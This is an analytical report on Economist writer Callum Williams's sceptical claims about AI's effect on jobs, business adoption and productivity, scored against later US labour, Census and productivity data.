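# Callum Williams's sceptical writing on AI, jobs and productivity, checked against later data

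## Who Callum Williams is and which claims are his

Callum Williams is a British journalist who has worked for *The Economist* since 2014 and is now its senior economics writer. His publisher's biography (Hachette Book Group, *Callum Williams*) gives his subjects as political economy, housing and the labour market. An older profile from his literary agent (Georgina Capel, *Callum Williams*) describes him as Britain economics correspondent, with an interest in the economies of Russia and Ukraine. He studied at Cambridge, Oxford and Harvard, where the economist Amartya Sen supervised him. His book, *The Classical School* (2020), tells the early history of economics through the lives of twenty thinkers.

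Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the heads of AI companies have warned of mass job loss, and some economists have predicted a leap in productivity. Many Americans believe the warnings. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey in which the average person puts their chance of losing their job within five years at 22%, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007-09. Williams has been sceptical since 2023. He holds that businesses adopt AI slowly, and when he last spoke about it at length, he said it had not yet affected jobs or productivity. More than three years of data are now available to check this kind of scepticism. But most of the sceptical articles a reader might credit to him are unsigned, so the first step is to establish which claims are his.

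### An unsigned newspaper

The Economist prints its articles without bylines, and explains the practice partly as a tradition that other publications have given up. Andreas Kluth, who then wrote for the newspaper, pointed out that its long special reports are among the exceptions. In *Why The Economist has no bylines*, Kluth (2008) also reported former editor Bill Emmott's view that journalists without bylines worry less about their own story and more about the reputation of the whole paper. That may be good for the paper, but it makes it harder to hold one writer to account.

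This report treats a claim as attributed to Williams if he made it under his own name, or if it appears in an article that he or a colleague has said he wrote. Two items qualify. The earlier is a July 2023 article on how slowly businesses adopt AI. Arjun Ramani, then the newspaper's global business and economics correspondent, introduced its main point in a newsletter with the words "as my colleague, Callum Williams, and I write this week" (reproduced on a blog by The Reductionist, in *AI Vey*). The two men wrote the article together, and nothing shows who contributed what.

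The other is a March 2025 interview on Manifold, a podcast hosted by Steve Hsu, a Michigan State University physicist who also founded a company selling AI for customer service. Williams told Hsu that his writing on AI had been "on the more bearish side". In the same sentence he changed "I've written" to "we've written", and he named no article. The remark is good evidence that he had written sceptically about AI by early 2025, but it doesn't help identify which pieces were his.

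There is strong circumstantial evidence that Williams wrote "The jobs apocalypse: a (very) short history", published on 14 May 2026. That day he was the guest for the item on AI and the labour market on "The Intelligence", The Economist's daily podcast. In its listing for the episode, *Fired alarm* (2026), The Economist promises a look at history that will show "just how unprecedented" the bullish scenarios would be. The article's subheading uses the same word: "Mass unemployment induced by AI would be unprecedented". But Williams may have been presenting a colleague's article, and neither he nor a colleague is on record as saying that he wrote it. It is therefore classed as a linked article, meaning one whose subject he presented at the time, and any score for it comes with that reservation.

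Five other articles look like his work and lack even that much support:

- "Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence" (May 2023)
- "AI is not yet killing jobs" (June 2023)
- "What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution?" (July 2024)
- "Why AI hasn't taken your job" (May 2025)
- "Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening" (November 2025)

Williams may have written some of the five unsigned articles. The profile by Improve the News Foundation lists AI and the future of employment among his subjects. The Economist's *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence* (2023) has a San Francisco dateline, as does the linked article of 2026. But a dateline doesn't identify the writer, and when the Australian site The Nightly reprinted the 2023 piece, it credited only The Economist. The May 2025 article returns to "a measure we introduced in 2023",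 according to a passage quoted in jsr6720's blog post *AI impact broadly underwhelms*. That ties the article to an earlier one in the same newspaper, but "we" could mean anyone who works there. All five therefore remain house articles, meaning unsigned pieces with no known tie to Williams, and count towards the newspaper's record rather than his.

The podcast test can also count against attributing an article to Williams. A January 2026 article on white-collar jobs fits his interests well, but Alex Domash presented it, so it would be odd to credit it to Williams based on its subject alone.

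Treating everything The Economist published on AI and jobs as Williams's work would also make him seem to contradict himself. *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (irvingwb, 2026) records that the lead article in the issue of 16 May 2026, two days after the linked article came out, was titled "Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse". By September the newspaper was taking the opposite view, in *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) attributes the accompanying estimate of 1m new American jobs to the newspaper, not to any individual.

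| Date | Title | Thesis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2023 | Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence | Predictions of an imminent economic revolution are overstated | House |
| June 2023 | AI is not yet killing jobs | There is little evidence so far of a hit to employment | House |
| July 2023 | Article on slow business adoption, with Arjun Ramani | Firms reorganise around new technology much more slowly than consumers take it up | Attributed |
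| 2 July 2024 | What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution? | The promised productivity boom has not appeared in the data | House |
| March 2025 | Manifold interview | Business adoption is slow, with no effect yet on jobs or productivity | Attributed |
| May 2025 | Why AI hasn't taken your job | White-collar employment shows no damage from AI | House |
| November 2025 | Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening | Use of AI is growing more slowly than investors assume | House |
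| January 2026 | Article on white-collar jobs | Office work grew through earlier waves of computing | House (Domash presented it) |
| 14 May 2026 | The jobs apocalypse: a (very) short history | Mass unemployment caused by AI would have no precedent | Linked |
| 16 May 2026 | Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse | Large job losses are worth preparing for | House |
| 4 September 2026 | The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here | AI is creating jobs faster than it destroys them | House |

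Williams's own record of sceptical claims is smaller than his reputation suggests, and it is more about AI adoption than jobs. No one can show that he wrote the newspaper's detailed articles on employment by occupation, so this report attributes them to the newspaper. If he did write them, his record here omits some of his successes or mistakes.

### Brexit, Russia and wishful reading

In the Manifold interview, Williams said he tries to keep his preferences out of his reading of economic data, a rule he took from Brexit. He strongly opposed Brexit, and he told Hsu that after the 2016 referendum part of him wanted the British economy to collapse as punishment for the vote. He thinks many people felt the same and so looked for evidence of a collapse that never came. He concluded that he "cannot allow my dislike of that event" to affect how he judges the numbers, but added that this is very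 hard in practice.

His second case was the Russian economy after the invasion of Ukraine. Analysts badly wanted Russia to suffer, he said, so they took every poor figure as a sign that sanctions had broken its economy. The recession of 2022 was mild. Conventional forecasters then said the real one would come in 2023, then in 2024, and by early 2025 he was again seeing articles about whether it would come that year. *The Economist* had reported that the Russian economy was resilient, and Williams believes events proved that right. He compared those forecasters with people who kept promising that business use of AI would take off in a few months.

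It is a good rule, but it protects against only one kind of error. Williams does not appear to dislike AI. He called it "completely amazing" and said he uses it all the time. He is more likely to go wrong by becoming attached to his position. A writer who has reported several times that nothing has happened yet has a stake in that remaining true, and can repeat "not yet" every year as easily as others repeat "next year". Williams seems to have recognised this, because in a line that the transcript garbles, he apparently concedes that events will eventually prove him wrong, "but for now" they had not.

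### What the statistics measure

Two monthly American surveys supply most of the evidence on jobs, and people often confuse them. The household survey (officially the Current Population Survey) asks people about their work and records each worker's occupation. It can show whether the country has fewer accountants, but its sample includes only a few people from any small occupation, so the figures for small occupations vary a lot from month to month. The payroll survey asks employers how many people are on their payroll and sorts jobs by industry, so an accountant's job at a hospital counts as a health-care job.

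The difference matters when a headline reports job losses in "tech". The Argument, an online magazine, explains that a fall of 57,000 jobs in the technology sector does not mean that AI has displaced 57,000 software developers. Some of the lost jobs will have been in recruitment or sales, and many developers work for banks and shops. Neither survey records why a job disappeared.

The *white-collar share* is the percentage of American workers in office, professional, managerial and sales occupations. Unlike a headcount, it has the advantage of staying the same in an ordinary recession that hits every kind of work equally. But it can also hold steady while firms stop hiring graduates and keep their older staff, and it can rise because factories and building sites are shedding workers.

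*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. The best-known estimate, by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues, is that around 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected. The Economist quoted it in its June 2023 article. Such numbers are not forecasts of job loss, though people often read them that way. If a tenth of a lawyer's work becomes quicker, the firm might employ fewer lawyers, or charge less and win more clients.

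An *adoption rate* is the share of businesses or workers who say they use AI. It depends heavily on the question, and is much lower when firms are asked whether they use AI in producing what they sell than when they are asked whether anyone on staff has tried a chatbot. It also depends on whether a survey counts each firm once or gives large employers more weight. *Diffusion* is the slower process behind these rates, in which a technology spreads through firms and places after its invention. Ramani's newsletter distinguishes diffusion from innovation, because innovation does not always lead to diffusion.

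Bennett School's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026), which reprints a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, describes *labour productivity* as the goods and services an economy produces divided by the hours worked to produce them. Suppose AI took over a tenth of all hours worked, the people affected found no other work, and the economy produced as much as before. Output per hour would rise by about 11%, because the same output would come from nine-tenths of the hours. If AI has already replaced workers on a large scale, then either productivity should have jumped or output should have fallen. A jump in productivity would not by itself show that AI had replaced workers, since productivity can rise for many reasons unrelated to AI.

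The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to employees as pay and benefits. It can fall even when employment does not, if the gains from a new technology go mainly to company owners.

### How to score a claim

Checking a claim means identifying its date, the statistic it rests on and the period it covers, then finding the later value of the same statistic. People most often skip the step of keeping to one series. A claim about the white-collar share has to be checked against the household survey, and a bad month for technology companies in the payroll survey does not refute it. Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so a claim about a particular month may look better or worse once the final number is in.

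A claim that nothing has happened yet needs to be checked differently from a forecast. "AI is not yet killing jobs" describes June 2023, so job losses in 2026 would not make it false, although better data for 2023 might. If the losses never come, that won't be evidence of foresight either. "Your job is (probably) safe" is a forecast, but it is hard to test because it includes "probably" and gives no end date. The most anyone can say for it is that it hasn't been proved wrong so far. The May 2025 article needs two separate assessments, because its headline reports that AI hasn't taken your job, while its subheading predicts that any "jobs-pocalypse" is a long way off.

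Some of the claims in Williams's interview are harder to check than others. He said that AI was not affecting jobs or productivity growth at the time of the interview. For business adoption he cited a US Census Bureau survey, which is easy to follow up. He named no statistic for jobs, so a scorer has to choose one, and the white-collar share is a reasonable choice only because his newspaper used it. He also complained that some economists at prestigious universities would not face the evidence of slow adoption, but that claim can't be checked because he declined to name them.

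The linked article's claim that mass unemployment caused by AI "would be unprecedented" needs a different kind of check. It is a claim about the past, so the way to test it is to look for a precedent. AI could still cause mass unemployment even if the claim is correct.

The same standard applies to bullish forecasts. An executive who says that AI will remove a given share of office jobs within five years deserves some credit for giving a number and a deadline, whatever the outcome. If the deadline passes and the executive sets a new one, the first forecast counts as a miss. The repeatedly postponed forecasts of a recession in Russia should have been counted the same way.

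## Employment statistics and forecasts of job loss

In May 2023 The Economist calculated how many jobs AI would destroy if estimates of AI exposure turned into job losses, then argued that this was unlikely. It used Eloundou and colleagues' estimates of how much of each job language models could affect, and converted them into job losses in two ways. The first assumed that a job disappears when AI automates more than half of its tasks, and the second that employment falls in proportion to the share of all the economy's tasks that AI automates. Both gave a net loss of about 15% of American jobs, or roughly 24m at 2023 employment levels. Some workers could move to industries short of staff, such as hospitality, but the newspaper thought unemployment might still reach about 15%, as it briefly did in 2020.

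This is close to a worst case, because both rules turn exposure directly into job losses.

The newspaper's main objection was that AI would replace workers slowly. Employers have often taken decades to replace people with machines, as they did with telephone operators, and many of the most exposed jobs are in teaching and other regulated fields. The delay would leave time for new kinds of work to appear. The article cited a 2020 paper by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that about 60% of the jobs in America did not exist in 1940. It also noted that in 2013 two Oxford researchers suggested automation could wipe out 47% of American jobs over the next decade or so, but the average rich-world unemployment rate roughly halved in the decade that followed. That comparison favours the sceptics a little, because rich countries were still recovering from the financial crisis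 in 2013 and unemployment was high to begin with.

### The white-collar share

A month later, "AI is not yet killing jobs" used American data on employment by occupation to examine white-collar workers, from back-office staff to copywriters, because many people thought generative AI threatened them most. If AI were destroying office jobs, white-collar workers' share of employment should fall. The Economist found little sign of damage. It ran the test again two years later, and *Why AI hasn't taken your job* (2025) reported that the share had risen very slightly over the previous year.

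Anyone can redo the test by adding the employment figures for two groups of occupations in the household survey published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The March and third-quarter rows below come from the Bureau's *Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026) and *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*.

| Period | Management and professional (%) | Sales and office (%) | White-collar share (%) |
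|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 average | 43.6 | 18.8 | 62.4 |
| 2024 average | 43.8 | 18.5 | 62.3 |
| March 2025 | 44.1 | 18.6 | 62.7 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 43.2 | 18.8 | 62.0 |
| March 2026 | 44.2 | 18.8 | 63.0 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 43.9 | 18.7 | 62.6 |
| October 2026 | 44.9 | 18.4 | 63.3 |

Because the share varies by season, March is best compared with March and summer with summer, and both comparisons show a rise. The October 2026 figure is the highest in the table, but there is no October 2025 figure to compare it with, because a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting data that month. By its own measure, the newspaper was therefore right in 2023 and 2025, and would still be right now.

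But the measure is weak. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, white-collar employment rose by about 520,000, while employment in all other occupations fell by 1.2m. Those losses, mainly in services and construction, account for about four-fifths of the rise in the white-collar share. The definition is also broad enough to include nurses and other health-care practitioners, whose numbers grew by about 530,000, more than the whole white-collar increase. Office and administrative support, the work people usually have in mind when they worry about AI, lost about 300,000 jobs. These headcounts don't show a boom in office work, though they are less reliable than the shares because the Bureau updates its population estimates every January.

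### Forecasts with deadlines

The best-known opposing forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The one-year mark passed in May 2026 without job losses or unemployment on that scale, but the forecast remains open until the five-year mark in May 2030.

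Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave a tighter deadline. Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* reports that in February 2026 he predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Suleyman was forecasting what AI will be able to do, and he could be right without many people losing their jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, said a decade ago that people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiology departments now use AI widely, with more than 500 imaging products cleared for sale in America, but the country is short of radiologists, whose job involves more than reading scans.

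Some of the executives have since softened their language. Newport counts Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those pulling back from talk of automation, citing his remarks at a conference in Australia in 2026. Amodei also softened his in May 2026, when he argued that if AI did 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. But by June he was warning that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

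Peter McCrory, the head of economics at his own company, disagrees with him. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. He found that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compared with other workers. He also wrote, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", but added "at least not because of AI", so a rise by July 2027 would not necessarily prove him wrong.

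So far the data strongly favour the sceptics. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Reaching 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, would require about 10m more Americans to be out of work and looking for a job. The rate excludes people who have given up looking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows the share of adults working or seeking work falling from 62.3% to 61.6% in the year to August 2026. An ageing population would also lower that share, and even if everyone behind the fall were counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 5%.

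### Two definitions of white-collar work

The November jobs report also showed that the two official surveys can be confusing to read together. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that revisions took another 78,000 off the two previous months. Yet the unemployment rate fell, and economists found the report hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and the two can easily conflict over a single month.

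A difference in definitions matters more over several years. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published the most worrying figures yet for office workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4m jobs. At about 31.9m, white-collar employment was 1.5m below the 33.4m that the 2005-19 trend would have produced.

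The household survey shows the white-collar share rising, while Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) shows white-collar employment falling. The survey also finds about 102m white-collar workers, more than three times the Burning Glass total. The most likely explanation is that Burning Glass counts workers by industry. Its core white-collar sectors are finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which leave out a hospital's accountants and include a business-services firm's cleaners. Both sets of figures can be right if hospitals hire administrators while banks and consultancies shrink.

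The 700,000 is a count of jobs, but the 1.5m depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its pre-pandemic pace. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap. Still, their figures seriously weaken the argument, based on the white-collar share, that office workers are doing fine, because the industries that employ many of them have been shrinking for more than three years.

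The same distinction affects a claim in the linked article of May 2026. The Economist reported that the share of working-age people with a job across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, was at a record high, and that America employed more people than ever in "AI-exposed" industries like law. In the household survey, the number of Americans in legal occupations fell from 1.95m to 1.76m between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, though the fall may not be real. It doesn't refute the newspaper's claim about law, which concerned the industry rather than the occupation and was published before the later quarter began.

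### The missing paralegals

The Economist's *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong* (January 2026), which is not known to be by Williams, shows how misleading figures for small occupations can be. It said that America had added about 3m white-collar jobs since late 2022 and had 21% more paralegals than three years earlier. A long-time reader doubted the paralegal figure and found that the government's annual data showed a fall of 2.6% between 2022 and 2025. The newspaper told the reader that it had used six-month moving averages of monthly records from the household survey.

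Estimating employment from the household survey is reasonable for a large group of workers, but not for paralegals. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that the survey reaches between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people a month, so each represents roughly 3,400 workers. At that ratio, about 500 respondents work in legal occupations, and only some of them are paralegals. The apparent loss of 185,000 legal jobs in the past year amounts to about 55 fewer people in the monthly sample. With so few respondents, changing the averaging period can change the result from a decline to a large increase.

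The reader's other objection, which would hold even if every figure were correct, was that the article gave no baseline. Employment in computing occupations grew by 9.8% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 20.5% between 2016 and 2019, and growth was slower in every category the reader checked. Technology firms' overhiring during the pandemic could explain some of this, but the slowdown wasn't limited to technology jobs. The article's claim about 3m white-collar jobs is much more reliable than its claim about paralegals because it rests on tens of thousands of respondents, but it also needed a comparison with earlier years.

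### Young workers

A small sample also makes it hard to see whether firms have stopped hiring beginners. Workers aged 20 to 24 hold only about 5% of management and professional jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If a fifth of them had to take stockroom or construction jobs instead, the white-collar share of employment would fall by less than half a percentage point. That share moved by more than that between the summers of 2025 and 2026.

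Brynjolfsson and his co-authors at Stanford got round this by using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers 3.5m to 5m full-time workers, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. They matched job titles to occupations, used estimates by Eloundou and colleagues to sort the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, and compared employment across the groups at each age.

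According to the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. There was no comparable gap among more experienced workers. Firms had mostly cut hiring rather than pushed people out, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

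The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but these aren't comparable with the 19% because they came from a statistical model that removed shocks affecting everyone at a firm, such as a general hiring freeze. The researchers now lead with the simpler comparison. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that the model's results have become more sensitive to how they set it up.

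Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations started to fall that year, before the launch. A review by Brookings, a Washington think-tank, cites their work and concludes that the evidence on AI and jobs is inconclusive. Other critics blame over-hiring in the pandemic, or remote work, which makes it harder to train juniors. Brynjolfsson replied in an interview with Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." He and his colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for remote work. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than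 in national surveys.

The strongest evidence against AI-driven job loss comes from unemployment data. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, found that since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting people out of work, the rate should have risen more for the most exposed. But the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last one. The Stanford payroll study finds the damage among workers early in their careers. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

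SIEPR also reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for rival explanations, the decline for young workers became notable only in 2024. This later date makes AI a more plausible cause, since the models of 2022 could do little of a junior employee's work. Interest rates and over-hiring probably started the slump in entry-level hiring, and AI has probably added to it since, though no one has measured how much.

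If that is right, it qualifies Williams's statement in March 2025 that AI was not affecting jobs. He was right about the workforce as a whole, and even the Stanford researchers, who have documented possible harm, find no sign of economy-wide displacement. But he may already have been wrong about people in their early twenties looking for exposed jobs, since the gap had reached 15% four months later. Amodei was right to single out entry-level work, but young people's employment in exposed occupations fell by 11% over three and a half years, far less than the half he warned about.

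## Business surveys and productivity statistics

Williams gave checkable figures on AI adoption, but not on jobs. In the Manifold interview of March 2025, he said that the share of businesses using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's survey, had risen from 4-5% in September 2023 to about 7%, or perhaps 12-13% if large employers are given more weight. He said the slow pace had surprised even him.

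Williams compared AI optimists with forecasters of a Russian recession. The optimists had pushed back the date when they expected adoption to take off more than once. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, they conceded that adoption would be slow but said it would take off in 2024. In 2024 they said to wait for the autumn, or for early 2025.

### Why firms are slow

Williams starts his explanation by noting that a consumer who likes an app can start using it the same day, whereas in a company the person who decides whether to buy a tool is often not the one who gains from it. Hsu, who was selling AI to call centres, said his system did the work about as well as a person for less than a tenth of the hourly cost, but few companies were adopting it. A manager who buys it hands most of his department to a machine he doesn't understand. The company keeps any savings, but he may lose his job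 if the system fails. Williams recognised this as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for a conflict between an organisation's interests and those of the people who act for it.

He then added some reasons of his own, several of them "thinking out loud". A language model ought to be easy to install because it needs far less new equipment than a tractor or an electrified factory did, but American firms are much larger and more bureaucratic than they were then, which might slow down even a simple technology. New companies can avoid the problem by building themselves around AI from the start, but Americans start businesses at a lower rate than in the 1960s and 1970s, despite a rise during the pandemic. He also speculated that people in the West have come to care more about avoiding big losses than about making big gains.

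*Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence*, written with Ramani for The Economist in July 2023, makes a similar case with more evidence. It argued that AI would have a muted economic effect unless millions of firms outside the technology centres reorganised themselves and their data around it. The early signs were poor. Official estimates found that only 1.6% of American firms used machine learning in 2020, and a fifth of rich-world firms still had no website. The article attributed slow adoption to weak competition, regulation and how tricky newer inventions were. It allowed that AI might spread faster than those inventions had, because software companies could build it into tools people already used.

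The article's argument about cost has held up less well than its argument about reorganisation. A complex ChatGPT query could then cost $1-2, so 20 in an hour would cost more than the median American hourly wage, and the article argued that AI could take years to become cheap enough for mass use. Less than two years later Hsu quoted a price that was a small fraction of a worker's wage, though he was a salesman describing a simpler task.

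### The Census series

| Period | What the Census Bureau asked about | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17-20% |
| Latest reading, reported December 2026 | Any business function | 25.0% |

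Williams remembered the survey fairly well, as showing a rise from 4-5% to 7%. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the starting figure as 3.7%, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) confirms the 7%. But Williams called the change "basically not much of an increase", although the share had almost doubled in a year and a half.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure as 25%, more than three times the earlier 7%. Much of that rise comes from a change in the survey question, so it is weaker evidence against Williams than it first appears. Until the autumn of 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", which brought in marketing, accounts and administration. The measured rate jumped from about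 10% to 17% or 18% almost at once.

About six points of the 21-point rise since September 2023 came under the old question, and seven or eight came under the new one. The other seven or eight, roughly a third of the total, came from the change of wording. A rough way to join the two series is to assume that the old question's figure would have kept growing in proportion to the new one's. The old question would then give 14-15% today, about double the figure Williams cited 20 months ago.

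Adoption started from a low base and has doubled about every year and a half, both before and after the interview. Williams was wrong to treat this quick growth as close to flat, but its steady pace also shows that the people he was mocking were wrong to expect a sudden take-off. According to TechInformed, actual use at first fell short of what firms had expected, then grew faster than expected use, and the two converged in late 2025. Lichtenberg reports that use is now 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

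The survey question has since changed again. Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI, to comply with an executive order. The latest reading probably includes answers to that version, so small recent movements are somewhat suspect.

The Economist's house article of November 2025 has held up less well than Williams's own claims. It estimated from the same survey that the employment-weighted share of businesses using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at firms employing more than 250 people, and concluded that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy". Whatever its cause, the drop didn't last, and under the new question the share of those large firms using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, by Willison's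 calculation. The article also described its figure as the share of Americans using AI at work, but the Bureau surveys businesses, so the figure can only approximate the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

### What workers and executives report

Surveys of workers give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three sources for late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of businesses used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, up from 31% a year earlier. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form.

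All three can be roughly right, because the Census figure counts each firm once and the other two give more weight to large employers. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only about a quarter of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and employ more than half of workers. Allen suggests that executives may also exaggerate because they are under pressure to show that they are using AI.

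The wording of the survey question also affected the results. European statisticians ask about both production and any business purpose, and find five times as many firms using AI for any purpose as using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the 7% of American firms using AI in production in early 2025, the figure Williams relied on, and estimated that about 34% were already using it for something. They concluded that the gap between eager workers and reluctant firms was "mostly illusory". That goes too far, because when the Census Bureau asked about use in any function, it found 17%, half their estimate. The economists think the Bureau would find more use if it listed specific technologies, as the Europeans do.

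Williams has a reasonable defence. He paraphrased the Census question as asking whether a business was "meaningfully using AI to do something big". The Bureau never used those words, but Allen notes that it chose the narrow wording to capture significant use. Many firms that have adopted AI also still make only shallow use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special Census supplement from the winter of 2025-26, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Williams is still mostly right if adoption means reorganising the firm, as it did in the 2023 article, but he was already out of date when he spoke if it means using the technology at work.

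### Forecasts of a productivity boom

Williams told Hsu that AI was having no impact on productivity growth. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, cites widely differing forecasts. Amodei projects growth of 10-20% a year, while Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add 0.5% in total over a decade. Goldman's forecast runs until 2033, and an extra 0.7% a year would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the world economy.

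Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study found the gap in young people's employment, wrote in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, which The Decoder notes is nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He reasoned that the economy had kept growing even though statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). But the passage quoted in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) also relies on economic growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. The government's first estimate for that quarter, published later, on 20 February, was 1.4%.

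The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, published that month, used the new data and put productivity growth in 2025 lower, at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average.

Official figures now put it at 2.3%, halfway between the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate from 2.1% in November. Neither miss is large, and part of the newspaper's may come from a difference in definition, because the Bureau's headline measure covers businesses outside farming while the newspaper used GDP for the whole economy.

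Brynjolfsson's account of 2025 has held up less well than his figure for it. His article's headline said that a "take-off" was finally visible, yet productivity had grown faster in 2024, by 3.2%. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1% higher than a year before. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes his longer-running bet that productivity growth will average 1.8% in the 2020s, whether or not AI is the reason. He is doing better on that bet, as productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

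### How much AI could have added

The February article also estimated AI's contribution to productivity growth directly. American workers used generative AI in 4.1% of all working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. A review of studies in real workplaces found that people using AI were typically 15-30% more productive. Multiplying the 1.6-percentage-point rise in use by that gain, AI would have added roughly 0.25-0.5 percentage points to productivity growth.

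The newspaper called this "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes workers put all the time they save to good use. Some will take longer breaks, and others will produce poor work that a colleague has to fix. Williams made a similar point to Hsu, suggesting that productivity can suffer when text becomes very easy to produce, because offices then circulate more of it.

But other assumptions make the estimate too low. The two readings of working hours are less than a year apart, so a full year at that pace would give a somewhat higher figure. The method also counts only the hours newly worked with AI, not any improvement in the hours people already worked with it. If better models raised the gain on the original 4.1% of hours from 20% to 30%, that would add another 0.4 points, about as much as the newspaper's whole estimate. The method also leaves out whatever firms gain by reorganising,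 which the newspaper considered the main benefit.

Heavier use in 2026 raises the estimate. The Census adoption rate rose by a little under half over the year. If the share of hours grew from 5.7% at the same pace, it would now be a bit above 8%, and the same multiplication would give 0.4-0.75 points. That would be a substantial contribution but not a boom, at between about a fifth and a third of the 2.1% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

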